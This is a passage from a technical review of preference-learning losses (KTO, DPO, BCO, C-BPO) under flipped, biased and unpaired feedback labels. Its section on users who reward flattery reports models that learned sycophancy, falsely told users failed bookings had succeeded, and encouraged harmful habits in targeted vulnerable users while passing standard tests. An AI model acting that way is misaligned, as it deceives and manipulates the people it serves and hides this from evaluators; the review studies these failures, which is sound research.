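But the reward may be low even when the label is correct. If training on mostly bad programs has also lowered the probability of the few that work, KTO gives a thumbs-up on a working program almost no weight, just as it would a mistaken label. A model that codes badly has the most to learn from these examples. KTO also can't filter out flipped labels at the start of training, when all labels still count equally.

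### When annotators contradict each other

Disagreement between annotators can produce the same data as random label errors, even though no one has made a mistake. A response with 60% thumbs-up may be a good one with many wrong labels, or one that 40% of people dislike.

Ethayarajh and colleagues have a theorem about such contradictions. It starts from preferences and concerns one prompt with exactly two possible responses, *a* and *b*. A share *p* of the recorded preferences, more than half, favors *a*, and the rest favor *b*. DPO's average loss is lowest when the difference in implied reward equals $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which means

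$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}.$$

If the reference model favors *b* strongly enough, the right-hand side is below 1, and the best DPO policy still generates the minority's choice more often than the majority's.

For KTO, each preference becomes one good and one bad label, so a fraction *p* of the labels on *a* are good, and a fraction $1-p$ of those on *b*. The theorem also assumes equal class weights and a threshold that stays fixed during each update. Under these conditions, every KTO update makes *a* more probable relative to *b*.

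Suppose 60% prefer *a*, but the reference model writes it only 10% of the time:

| Policy | Beta at 1 | Beta at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 10% |
| DPO, best policy | 14% | 86.5% |
| Logistic loss on the split labels, right threshold | 20% | 99.7% |
| KTO, limit of endless training | 100% | 100% |

*Probability of the response that the majority prefers.*

The theorem compares where DPO ends up with the direction in which KTO moves. DPO's first update also favors *a*, and its gradient is twice as large as KTO's if both start from the reference model with a threshold of zero. But DPO stops at 14%, while KTO continues for as long as training lasts, so a short KTO run could easily end below 14%.

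With beta at 0.1, a common setting, DPO makes *a*, the choice of the 60% majority, more likely than *b* unless the reference model makes *b* more than 58 times as likely as *a*. The majority's choice is more likely to lose out when opinion is almost evenly divided. At 51% to 49%, a reference model that makes *b* 1.5 times as likely as *a* is enough. Splitting the pairs into single labels does not alone guarantee that the majority's choice ends up more likely. In the third row of the table, the logistic loss on the same single labels also leaves *a* less likely than *b* when beta is 1.

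The assumption of equal class weights also matters. If 55% of annotators prefer *a*, the reference model already writes *a* 90% of the time, and good labels have 4/3 the weight of bad ones, KTO's first update makes *a* less probable relative to *b*. That weighting is within the range KTO's inventors recommend.

Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that KTO has better worst-case outcomes for "intransitivity", but the theorem covers only two responses, and a circular preference needs at least three. They also acknowledge that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness. In this example, a model trained indefinitely with KTO would never produce *b*, even though 40% of people prefer it, whereas DPO's best policy is a compromise between the votes and the reference model.

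### Experiments with wrong labels

The most direct test would be to flip a known share of unpaired good-or-bad labels and train the same language model once with a sigmoid loss and once with a logistic loss, but nobody appears to have published one. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend DPO for preferences with little noise and few contradictions, and KTO otherwise. They believe noise explains why KTO did so well on public datasets, but they didn't vary the amount of noise.

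*SeaPO* (2025) compares DPO and KTO on pairs whose rejected response was picked at random from the remaining responses, so that response may well have been correct. After training on these pairs, DPO's results were slightly volatile and KTO's improved modestly. Most of the label errors in this data are good responses labeled as bad.

The clearest comparison for single labels comes from image classification. *Planning to Learn* (2026) compares the multiclass logistic loss with an exact policy gradient on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with some labels flipped. The policy gradient maximizes the probability of the recorded label instead of its logarithm, so it resembles KTO's loss. It made more errors when the labels were clean, but fewer on average when at least 20% were flipped. At 30% noise, the network trained with the logistic loss at first gave the flipped labels less probability,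 then gradually memorized them.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) tested training language models on mathematics problems with a corrupted answer key. Training still worked well with 60% of the answers wrong, but with 90% wrong it did worse than training on a single correct example. If good-or-bad labels were flipped at random, training could not tolerate more than half of them being wrong. But a wrong answer key mostly withholds rewards from correct solutions and rarely rewards a particular wrong one, so many corrupted problems probably taught the model little rather than teaching it to prefer wrong solutions.

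The best evidence on the loss's shape in language models comes from preference pairs. Nishimori and colleagues replaced DPO's logistic loss with a sigmoid loss on the same reward difference. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets, after randomly switching the preferred and rejected responses in up to 40% of the pairs.

| Dataset | Loss | No flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
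|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | Logistic (DPO) | 84.5 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| Anthropic-HH | Sigmoid | 85.8 | 84.4 | 83.9 | 82.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Logistic (DPO) | 60.3 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 55.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Sigmoid | 63.3 | 63.5 | 62.8 | 60.7 |

*Win rates against reference responses in percent, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, from Nishimori and colleagues.*

The sigmoid loss did better at every flip rate, including with no added flips. As added flips rose from zero to 40%, DPO lost 4.9 points on Anthropic-HH and 4.8 on UltraFeedback, while the sigmoid loss lost 3.7 and 2.6. Greater robustness to flips therefore accounts for about one to two points of its lead at 40%. The corrected logistic loss did no better than plain DPO, even though the researchers gave it the true flip rate.

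The gap was much larger for a small network trained to tell which of two handwritten digits was higher. With 30% of the labels flipped, its accuracy was 80.9% with the sigmoid loss and 66.2% with the logistic loss. The network had far more opportunity to memorize wrong labels because it made 100 passes through its data, while the language model made only one.

In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback pairs with 5% to 30% of the labels flipped. ROPO, whose loss mixes logistic and sigmoid terms, won 55.6% of comparisons with a DPO model trained without flips at the lowest flip rate and 56.9% at the highest. Dr.DPO, another method for noisy pairs, fell from 51.3% to 33.8%. ROPO's jump to 65.0% at a flip rate of 20% suggests that the test was noisy. ROPO also filters out suspicious pairs, so its results may not be due to its loss alone. Cho and colleagues included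 a version of KTO in their main comparison, but not in the test with flipped labels.

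## Labels that err in a consistent direction

Randomly flipped labels weaken the signal, but enough data still recovers the right ranking. Other errors depend on the response, the rater or how the developer gathers the labels. More data doesn't remove these errors, because every new batch contains them too.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to review a weak business plan, and the reference model is equally likely to write an honest critique or flattery. If people judged carefully, 70% would approve of the critique and 30% of the flattery. Now suppose half of the people who should reject the flattery enjoy it and press thumbs-up, while 30% of those who should approve of the critique resent it and press thumbs-down. Approval falls to 49% for the critique and rises to 65% for the flattery.

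| Labels | Approval of critique | Approval of flattery | Chance of critique, beta at 1 | Chance of critique, beta at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70% | 30% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 20% flipped at random | 62% | 38% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| Swayed by flattery | 49% | 65% | 34% | 0.1% |

*Target policies under the logistic loss with the right threshold.*

With 20 swayed labels on each response, the critique would still by chance get more thumbs-up than the flattery about 12% of the time. With 2,000 labels on each, it almost never would. Lowering beta offsets random flips but makes this error worse. The sigmoid loss doesn't help either, because the flattery is now above KTO's 50% cut-off for equal class weights and the critique is below it.

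### Silence counted as a thumbs-down

Some datasets contain no real bad labels. Han and colleagues gave a 0 to every message without a heart, although many of those messages must have been good. Learning from such data is called positive-unlabeled learning, because the data consists of a set of known good examples and a set of unsorted good and bad ones.

The harm depends on which good responses get a mark. Let *c* be the chance that a user marks a response they like. If a share *q* of users like it, it gets a mark with probability *cq*. When *c* is small, the log-odds of a mark are

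$$\log\frac{cq}{1-cq}\approx\log c+\log q.$$

If *c* is the same for every response, the threshold can absorb $\log c$. The remaining reward is $\log q$, which leads to the distribution of good responses, $p^+$. Treating silence as a thumbs-down then changes the target policy without changing the ranking of responses. But if *c* varies between responses, $\log c$ becomes part of the reward. In the data that Han and colleagues used, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. If those messages were no better than the others, the word would add $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ to their reward.

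### Subtracting the good share

*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* uses a method called C-BPO to train a model to imitate one user's writing. The bad examples are other people's texts, which also contain much that the user would write, such as the standard phrasing of a scientific abstract. A plain classifier loss penalizes this shared writing too, and C-BPO is meant to correct for that.

The correction assumes that a share $\alpha$ of other people's texts follow the same distribution as the user's, and that the rest are truly different:

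$$p_{\text{others}}=\alpha\,p_{\text{user}}+(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{different}}.$$

DDRO and RDRO split the reference model's output in the same way. The average loss over a mixture is the weighted sum of the averages over its parts, so

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb E_{\text{different}}[\ell_{\text{bad}}]=\mathbb E_{\text{others}}[\ell_{\text{bad}}]-\alpha\,\mathbb E_{\text{user}}[\ell_{\text{bad}}].$$

The right-hand side needs only the two sets that the developer already has, so nobody has to sort other people's texts. For example, suppose $\alpha$ is 0.4 and the classifier gives texts like the user's an 80% probability of being good and different texts a 30% probability. Their losses under a bad label are 1.61 and 0.36, which average 0.86 over the mixture. Subtracting $0.4\times1.61$ leaves 0.21, and dividing by 0.6 gives 0.36, the loss on the different texts alone.

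Adding the usual loss on the user's texts gives the C-BPO objective:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{\text{user}}[\ell_{\text{good}}]+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\max\Big\{0,\;\mathbb E_{\text{others}}[\ell_{\text{bad}}]-\alpha\,\mathbb E_{\text{user}}[\ell_{\text{bad}}]\Big\}.$$

The clamp at zero prevents a form of overfitting. A flexible model can memorize the user's training texts and give them a 99% probability of being good, which raises their loss under a bad label to 4.6. If the average loss on other people's texts is 1, the difference is $1-0.4\times4.6=-0.84$. An average of logistic losses can't be negative, so this estimate is wrong. Without the clamp, the model could keep lowering it by memorizing more. Once the difference falls below zero, the clamp removes it from the update and leaves only the ordinary loss on the user's texts.

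Until then, the correction also makes the model imitate the user more strongly. If *p* is the classifier's probability that one of the user's texts is good, the correction raises the text's weight from $1-p$ to $1-p+\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}p$. When $\alpha$ is 0.4, the weight approaches 0.67 instead of zero as *p* approaches 1. When $\alpha$ is 0.5, the weight is always 1, so the user's texts have the same effect as in ordinary fine-tuning, scaled by beta.

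### Does the mixture exist?

The mixture is hard to defend literally, since the user wrote none of the other people's texts. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* argues instead that every text combines features that all users share with features specific to its author. But shared features within every text don't justify the formula's subtraction, which requires some whole texts to be like the user's and the others to be different.

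A plain loss also does not obviously penalize the shared features. They occur in both classes, so if the classes have equal weight, the first update raises them as much as it lowers them. An imbalance can arise only later, when the two classes have different gradient weights. The paper calls $\alpha$ an "empirical correction coefficient", which seems accurate.

To estimate $\alpha$, the method trains a small classifier on text embeddings to tell the user's texts from other people's. It then divides the classifier's average score on other people's texts by its average score on held-out texts from the user. The estimate is 0 if the classifier separates the two perfectly and 1 if it can't separate them at all. An embedding that captures topic but misses style would therefore make the user look more ordinary than they are.

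The main experiments used Mistral-7B on five writing tasks, with equal numbers of texts from the user and from other people. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the output shares with what the user actually wrote:

| Task | Starting model | Fine-tuning on the user's texts | KTO | BCO | CoPE (uses DPO) | C-BPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.357 | 0.378 | 0.370 | 0.373 | 0.392 | 0.398 |
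| Product reviews | 0.289 | 0.319 | 0.298 | 0.315 | 0.335 | 0.353 |
| Reddit posts | 0.253 | 0.278 | 0.269 | 0.272 | 0.281 | 0.291 |
| News headlines | 0.200 | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.205 | 0.215 |
| Paper titles | 0.514 | 0.510 | 0.491 | 0.507 | 0.519 | 0.539 |

*ROUGE-1 scores, from* *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*.

KTO and BCO did worse than fine-tuning on every task. Their learning rate was between a tenth and a hundredth of the rate for fine-tuning, so they may have learned less about the user. A low learning rate can't explain the results on headlines and titles, where treating other people's texts as bad made the model worse than it was before training with either method.

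C-BPO had the best ROUGE-1 score on all five tasks. KTO and BCO also did worse when the other texts came from users similar to the target user, which fits the idea that overlap causes the damage. The source of C-BPO's lead is less certain because the main comparison doesn't include a version of BCO with an added fine-tuning loss, which would show how much of the lead comes from stronger imitation.

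### Users who reward flattery

Thumbs-down buttons give developers real "bad" labels, but people may still approve of the wrong things. The best-known case is the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI believes that the changes in the GPT‑4o update, including the added reward for thumbs-up, together weakened the primary reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. But the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI hasn't published a test that removes only the thumbs-up reward, so how much that reward contributed is unknown.

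The tests before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and judged such trials partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down, so if those labels favored flattery, the test would too. The users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

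Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the problem with simulated users. In each round, Llama-3-8B-Instruct talked to the users, and a language model playing the user rated the conversations. They labeled the highest-rated conversations good and the lowest-rated bad, trained the model on them once with KTO, and started the next round with the new model.

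In one setting, the model tried to book a flight or a table and the booking tool failed. The simulated user couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users wanted support for habits such as drinking or gambling, and the model learned to encourage them. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had safety training and rarely showed them.

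Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the second setting reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and still gave the others sensible advice. Random errors in 2% of labels would hardly matter, but these errors were concentrated on users whom the prompt described as gullible or dependent. Most labels for those users were misleading. The sensible labels from other users came with different prompts, so they did little to correct the misleading ones.

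Attempts to prevent this worked only partly. Adding standard safety data had little effect, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. When GPT-4o-mini removed harmful conversations before training, the booking model stopped lying but learned to steer users away from booking. After training with 2% vulnerable users, the model scored the same as the original on tests for sycophancy and toxicity, because those tests didn't contain the cues that triggered the behavior.

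### What the labels caused and what the loss caused

In early experiments, Williams and colleagues saw similar behavior with a form of Expert Iteration, which fine-tunes the model on only its highest-rated conversations. This method uses no bad examples, threshold or sigmoid, though the behavior emerged more slowly and less reliably than with KTO. OpenAI's update involved a third method, reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The direction of the error therefore comes from the labels, while the loss and its settings affect how fast and how far the model follows them.

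The simulation can't show how common such labels are, because Williams and colleagues designed its users to reward bad behavior. Some evidence comes from real ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. Conversations where this potential was moderate or severe had an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings.

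Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given before the message was sent can't reflect that regret. However, these conversations were more common in areas such as relationships and health, which people may rate differently for other reasons, so the finding doesn't prove that users approved *because* of the harmful element.

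### Who leaves a rating

Even if every rating is sincere, the people who leave one may not be typical. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), 372 users of Cider Chat, a chat tool for software developers, rated only about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%) over nine weeks. Feedback was more common on Meta's BlenderBot 3. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that 31% of users rated at least one message, and that users gave a thumbs-up to 2.6% of the chatbot's messages and a thumbs-down to 2.2%.

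If satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings at different rates, the log-odds of a good label shift, just as they do when a developer discards examples of one class. A threshold can correct for a shift that is the same for all responses to a prompt, but not for one that varies between them, because a varying shift can change which response the classifier scores higher.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found that people chatting with AI characters in Meta's apps often gave no thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, but did react to the final answer. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with either kind of response, and that satisfied users press thumbs-up 1% of the time after a question and 4% of the time after an answer. Dissatisfied users press thumbs-down 2% of the time after both. In 10,000 conversations of each kind, the questions get 80 thumbs-up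 and 40 thumbs-down, and the answers get 320 and 40. Thumbs-up make up 67% of the labels for questions and 89% for answers, although users are equally satisfied with both. With beta at 0.1, the logistic loss would favor the answer over the question by a factor of about a million.

Nie and colleagues found other patterns of this kind. Users tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common. The ratio of good to bad labels also differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict the label from the type of conversation, the same shortcut that BCO's prompt weights are meant to remove. The predictions of their user-feedback models also depended too much on the mood of earlier turns. They chose to use these models only to help rank candidate responses for fine-tuning, not as a direct reward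 in reinforcement learning.

Han and colleagues did optimize such a signal, with a separate reward model that predicted hearts. They combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety and tested two weights on live users:

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
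| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

*From Han and colleagues.*

With the higher weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The reward model's average scores still had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in hearts across ten earlier chatbots. A more accurate reward model would have led to the same habits, because people did give hearts to goodbyes.

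Feedback can also skew negative. *WildFeedback* (2024), which built training data from users' reactions in chat logs, found that people were more likely to give feedback when they were dissatisfied. A developer who combines hearts with written complaints may therefore get the good and bad labels from different moments and people.

In principle, weighting each label by the inverse of the probability that the user would leave it removes the bias. But those probabilities can't be estimated from the labels alone, because nobody knows how satisfied the users who left no label were. Asking a random sample of users for ratings would help, provided most of them answered. Outside raters can check only part of the problem. On BlenderBot 3, crowdworkers were more likely to rate a message "good" if a user had given it a thumbs-up. This suggests that the thumbs ratings are informative, but not that the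 rated messages are typical.

### Complaints that apply to one person

A label can also be right for the user who gave it and wrong for other users. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) extracted criticism from real conversations and had a language model decide whether it should apply to anyone asking the same question. The model decided that it should in only 47.9% of cases. In one example, a user asked for a pasta recipe and later said that it should be vegan. A thumbs-down for that reason would mark a good recipe as bad.

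Whether the remaining criticism helps depends partly on how the benefit is measured. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that using the content of users' complaints improved results on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that AI judges miss the benefit. They asked models to revise a flawed response with or without the user's feedback, and examined the cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the problem. In those cases from real conversations, the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the corrected response just 34% of the time for the larger of two models and 54% for the smaller one.

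Those two figures are uncertain because the automatic check for whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed only weakly with human annotators on real conversations. The check agreed well with annotators on responses with deliberately inserted errors, where the judge chose the corrected version in 55% and 81% of cases. Many published comparisons between training methods also rely on AI judges, whose errors may consistently favor one method over another.

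## When unpaired labels match paired preferences

The KTO, BCO and DDRO papers each report results as good as DPO's, or better, without training on pairs. In nearly all of these experiments, though, the researchers got the good-or-bad labels by splitting up preference pairs. The experiments therefore test whether training can work without knowing which responses were paired, but not whether a developer could have skipped the comparisons and collected thumbs-up ratings instead.

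### What each comparison holds fixed

Suppose annotators have made 1,000 comparisons, each between two responses to a different prompt. Researchers can set DPO against a method for single labels in three ways:

| Training data | Responses | Judgments behind them | What differs from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, for DPO | 2,000 | 1,000 comparisons | – |
| The same pairs, split | 2,000 | 1,000 comparisons | The loss |
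| One response kept per prompt | 1,000 | 1,000 comparisons | The loss and the amount of text |
| Labels collected singly | 2,000 | 2,000 ratings | The loss, the labels and usually the prompts |

Splitting the pairs is the cleanest test of the loss. Keeping only one response per prompt also removes every case in which a prompt has both a good and a bad response, but it saves no annotation because someone still had to read both responses to label the remaining one.

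The labeling budget depends on what a developer counts. For each comparison, a labeler reads two responses and gives one judgment, so the reading needed for 1,000 comparisons would also cover 2,000 single ratings. If the labels are clicks from users, they cost almost nothing, but their number is limited by how many users click.

Rating two responses separately can also give more information than comparing them. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it holds at most one bit, and splitting it into two labels adds no information. Two separate ratings can hold two bits, because both responses may be good or both bad, but in those cases the ratings don't show which response is better.

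### Rejected responses that aren't bad

Splitting a preference pair into separate "good" and "bad" examples labels the losing response bad, even though it may be acceptable and have lost only to a better one. Suppose 80% of a model's responses to a prompt are acceptable, and annotators always prefer an acceptable response to an unacceptable one. Both responses are acceptable in 64% of random pairs, so 64% of the "bad" labels are wrong. A "good" label is wrong only when both responses are unacceptable, which happens in 4% of pairs.

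These errors do less damage than you would expect from their number. Across many pairs, an acceptable response wins 60% of the time and an unacceptable one 10%, so the labels still rank them correctly on average. But most responses in a real dataset have only one label, so the model has to average over similar responses.

*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) measured how bad rejected responses are. GPT-4o-mini compared the responses in two test sets with those of LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the model to be improved. On KTO-Mix-14k, a public dataset made by splitting pairs, the "bad" responses won 47.3% of the comparisons, with ties counted as half. Training on them as bad examples therefore meant suppressing text about as good as the model's own. On UltraFeedback pairs, the figure was 40.0%.

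Split pairs also hide the problem of the missing normalising constant. In the earlier three-response example, the easy and the hard prompt needed very different thresholds. Suppose instead that people compare the responses according to the Bradley-Terry model, with the log-odds as rewards. Only differences in reward affect their choices, and these differences are the same on both prompts. If researchers draw the pairs in the same way for both prompts and then split them, the labels have the same proportions on each prompt and one threshold fits both. A method can therefore do well on split pairs and still do poorly on real thumbs-up data.

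### KTO against DPO at different scales

Ethayarajh and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on split pairs. They trained four Pythia models (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and three Llama models (7, 13 and 30 billion) on a mixture of Anthropic-HH, OpenAssistant and SHP. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the datasets' target responses for ordinary fine-tuning.

When the models were first fine-tuned in the ordinary way, KTO performed as well as DPO at every size. For the smaller models, this is little evidence about how unpaired labels compare with paired preferences. In a related comparison on the same models, alignment gave almost no improvement over fine-tuning alone up to 7 billion parameters, so the two methods had little room to differ.

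KTO's clear wins over DPO came without prior fine-tuning. It did better on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. Without that step, DPO models tended to ramble and invent whole conversations, while KTO kept responses at about their original length. At 13 and 30 billion parameters, KTO alone was also competitive with fine-tuning followed by KTO. This helps developers who want to skip a training stage, but most developers fine-tune first, and DPO was designed for that.

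Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested a much cruder method for binary labels. They adapted PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF, to train on a fixed dataset, and gave every preferred response a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1 instead of using a reward model. This method matched DPO on every model except Llama-30B, though it was unstable and sensitive to its settings. So at most of these sizes, matching DPO on split pairs didn't require KTO's loss.

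### One response per prompt

KTO's largest reported advantage comes from Zephyr-β-SFT, trained for one pass through UltraFeedback. Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained a version on just one randomly chosen response from each pair.

| Test | Before alignment | DPO | KTO, both responses | KTO, one response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
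| TydiQA (questions in several languages) | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended chat) | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |

*Scores in percent, from Ethayarajh and colleagues.*

KTO still beat DPO by 10 points on GSM8K and 5.8 on BBH when trained on half the text, with no pairs left. It scored a few points lower than KTO trained on both responses, but did better on TydiQA, the one test where training on both had made the model worse.

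The one-response version also controls for the number of updates. Ethayarajh and colleagues used batches of 32 throughout. If that means 32 pairs for DPO and 32 single responses for KTO, one pass through the split data takes twice as many updates as one pass through the pairs. *Humanline* (2025) avoids this by doubling KTO's batch size. With one response per prompt, KTO takes the same number of updates as DPO even without a larger batch, so extra updates can't explain the remaining lead.

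The weak point in the comparison is that DPO barely changed the starting model's abilities on these tests, raising the GSM8K score by one point and lowering the BBH score by two. A different learning rate or beta might have improved its results. The GSM8K sample was also probably only 200 problems, which would make a gap of 10 points only about two standard errors.

### Human judges and GPT-4

Ethayarajh and colleagues repeated the test with Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, where contributors responded to the same prompt independently. The responses therefore resemble naturally unpaired data, although the labels still come from preferences. Many prompts have several responses, so keeping one per prompt removed 72% of the training data.

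With GPT-4 as the judge, the models beat the dataset's own responses in 60.0% of cases after DPO, 65.2% after KTO on all responses and 63.1% after KTO on one per prompt. Each figure has a 90% confidence interval of nearly 4 points either way. The intervals overlap, so the result is stronger evidence that KTO does about as well as DPO with 72% less data than that it does better.

The difference between KTO and DPO was larger with human judges than with GPT-4, and only the human result was significant. Annotators compared the two aligned models' answers with the dataset's responses on 214 prompts, after researchers removed questions that needed expertise, such as coding. They preferred KTO's answers to the dataset's in 72.9% of cases, and DPO's in 62.1%.

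The human verdicts matched GPT-4's in 68.7% of cases for KTO and 65.9% for DPO. That isn't much, since they would have agreed about 57% and 52% of the time if the two had judged independently at those win rates. The human result is the best evidence that KTO can produce answers people like more than DPO's, but it comes from one model, one dataset and a few hundred judgments. The annotators also never compared KTO's answers directly with DPO's.

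### Less favorable results and the learning rate

In the 2024 version of their paper, Jung and colleagues fine-tuned StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B on the preferred responses, then trained both on split pairs. KTO achieved only about half of DPO's gain on Anthropic-HH. The logistic loss with BCO's moving threshold did much better than KTO, and it beat DPO with StableLM on Anthropic-HH and with Mistral on UltraFeedback. Because it used the same single labels as KTO, the labels alone can't explain KTO's shortfall.

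The learning rate is one possible cause. Jung and colleagues used $10^{-6}$ for every method, which is twice DPO's default but a fifth of the rate that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO. They say KTO's best rate is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's.

If KTO needs larger steps than DPO, it will have made less progress by the end of one pass at the same learning rate, and a test at that point will partly measure how far each model has progressed in training. In that case, Ethayarajh and colleagues' main experiments, which used DPO's default learning rate, understate KTO's performance. They report results at their recommended settings only for KTO, so those results don't show how it would compare with an equally well-tuned DPO.

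KTO's performance also depends on beta, which Jung and colleagues fixed at 0.1. In Guo, Li and Chen's search on the same dataset, KTO beat DPO with a lower beta. KTO's poor result on Anthropic-HH may therefore be due more to its settings than to a limit of binary labels.

Higuchi and Suzuki compared DDRO, their density-ratio method, with DPO on UltraFeedback pairs. In this version of the dataset, the preferred response is the highest-scoring of four and the rejected one is chosen at random from the rest, so the two may have nearly equal scores. They trained three Pythia models and LLaMA 7B, splitting the pairs into individually labelled responses for DDRO. DDRO did about as well as DPO or slightly better on reasoning, mathematics, general knowledge, truthfulness and chat. But all four models had at most 7 billion parameters, a range in which Ethayarajh and colleagues had found little benefit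 from any alignment method, so these results, too, are only weak evidence that unpaired labels can match paired preferences.

### Comparisons by other researchers

Researchers who invent a method usually know how to tune it well, and may tune competing methods less carefully. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight existing methods with equal care. They grouped the losses into pairwise ones, which depend on the difference between two responses' scores, and pointwise ones, which score each response separately. All methods used the same training pairs.

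After tuning, no method did clearly better than DPO, and whether a loss was pairwise or pointwise mattered more than which score it used. Two of the losses show the contrast especially well. ORPO and ASFT both score a response by the log-odds of the model producing it, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where *p* is a probability adjusted for length. Neither needs a reference model. With beta added, the parts of their losses that deal with preferences are

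$$\text{ORPO: } -\log\sigma\big(\beta(u_w-u_l)\big),\qquad \text{ASFT: } -\log\sigma(\beta u_w)-\log\sigma(-\beta u_l),$$

where $u_w$ and $u_l$ are the scores of the preferred and the rejected response. These are the DPO loss and the logistic loss with a threshold of zero, applied to a different score. ASFT's loss is an upper bound on ORPO's for the same reason that BCO's is an upper bound on DPO's.

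Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the difference in quality to biases specific to each prompt. Shifts common to both responses to a prompt cancel out in a pairwise loss, but training with a pointwise loss goes partly toward fitting them. They found that the methods' performance differed mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

This is the strongest evidence for pairs, but it is incomplete. The pointwise group included neither KTO nor BCO. Three of its four losses have a fixed threshold of zero, which Jung and colleagues found limits how well the logistic loss performs. The fourth, Cal-DPO, also contains a term that depends on the difference within the pair, so it isn't purely pointwise. A moving threshold might have narrowed the gap between pointwise and pairwise losses, but it can't remove shifts that vary by prompt.

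The effect may also be small in practice. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) ranked KTO third of five methods at both model sizes in its ranking. In the core comparison, methods with a reference model differed by 0.7 percentage points at 0.5 billion parameters and 1.2 points at 1.5 billion. The paper estimates that changing DPO's loss shifts results by about 1 point, compared with about 10 for the general type of training and about 50 for model size. It concludes that developers can safely use plain DPO. That conclusion is about which loss to use once the pairs exist, so it doesn't help developers decide whether to collect them.

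In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) compared DPO and KTO on small amounts of preference data in three fields. They used 1% or 10% of each dataset, so their samples ranged from 125 business pairs to about 11,000 medical ones.

| Starting model | Field | DPO, 1% | KTO, 1% | DPO, 10% | KTO, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | General | 17.0 | 16.4 | 18.0 | 18.8 |
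| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | General | 12.1 | 14.4 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Meerkat-7B | Medicine | 8.7 | 6.4 | 11.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-UltraMedical | Medicine | 2.6 | 3.7 | 7.8 | 14.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Business | Business | 15.0 | 15.7 | 16.0 | 16.7 |
| Finance-Llama-8B | Business | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.4 |

*Length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates in percent, from Lee and colleagues.*

KTO was ahead in 9 of the 12 comparisons, including all six with Llama and three of the other six. Most of the gaps were under 3 points. The choice of starting model seems to matter at least as much as the choice between the two methods.

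### When a response can fail on its own

The problem of good responses with bad labels doesn't arise with computer programs, because software can test each one by itself. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training with both DPO and KTO on the same pool of candidate programs. DPO used pairs of one program that passed the tests and one that failed. KTO used programs individually labeled pass or fail, including those that had no counterpart to pair with.

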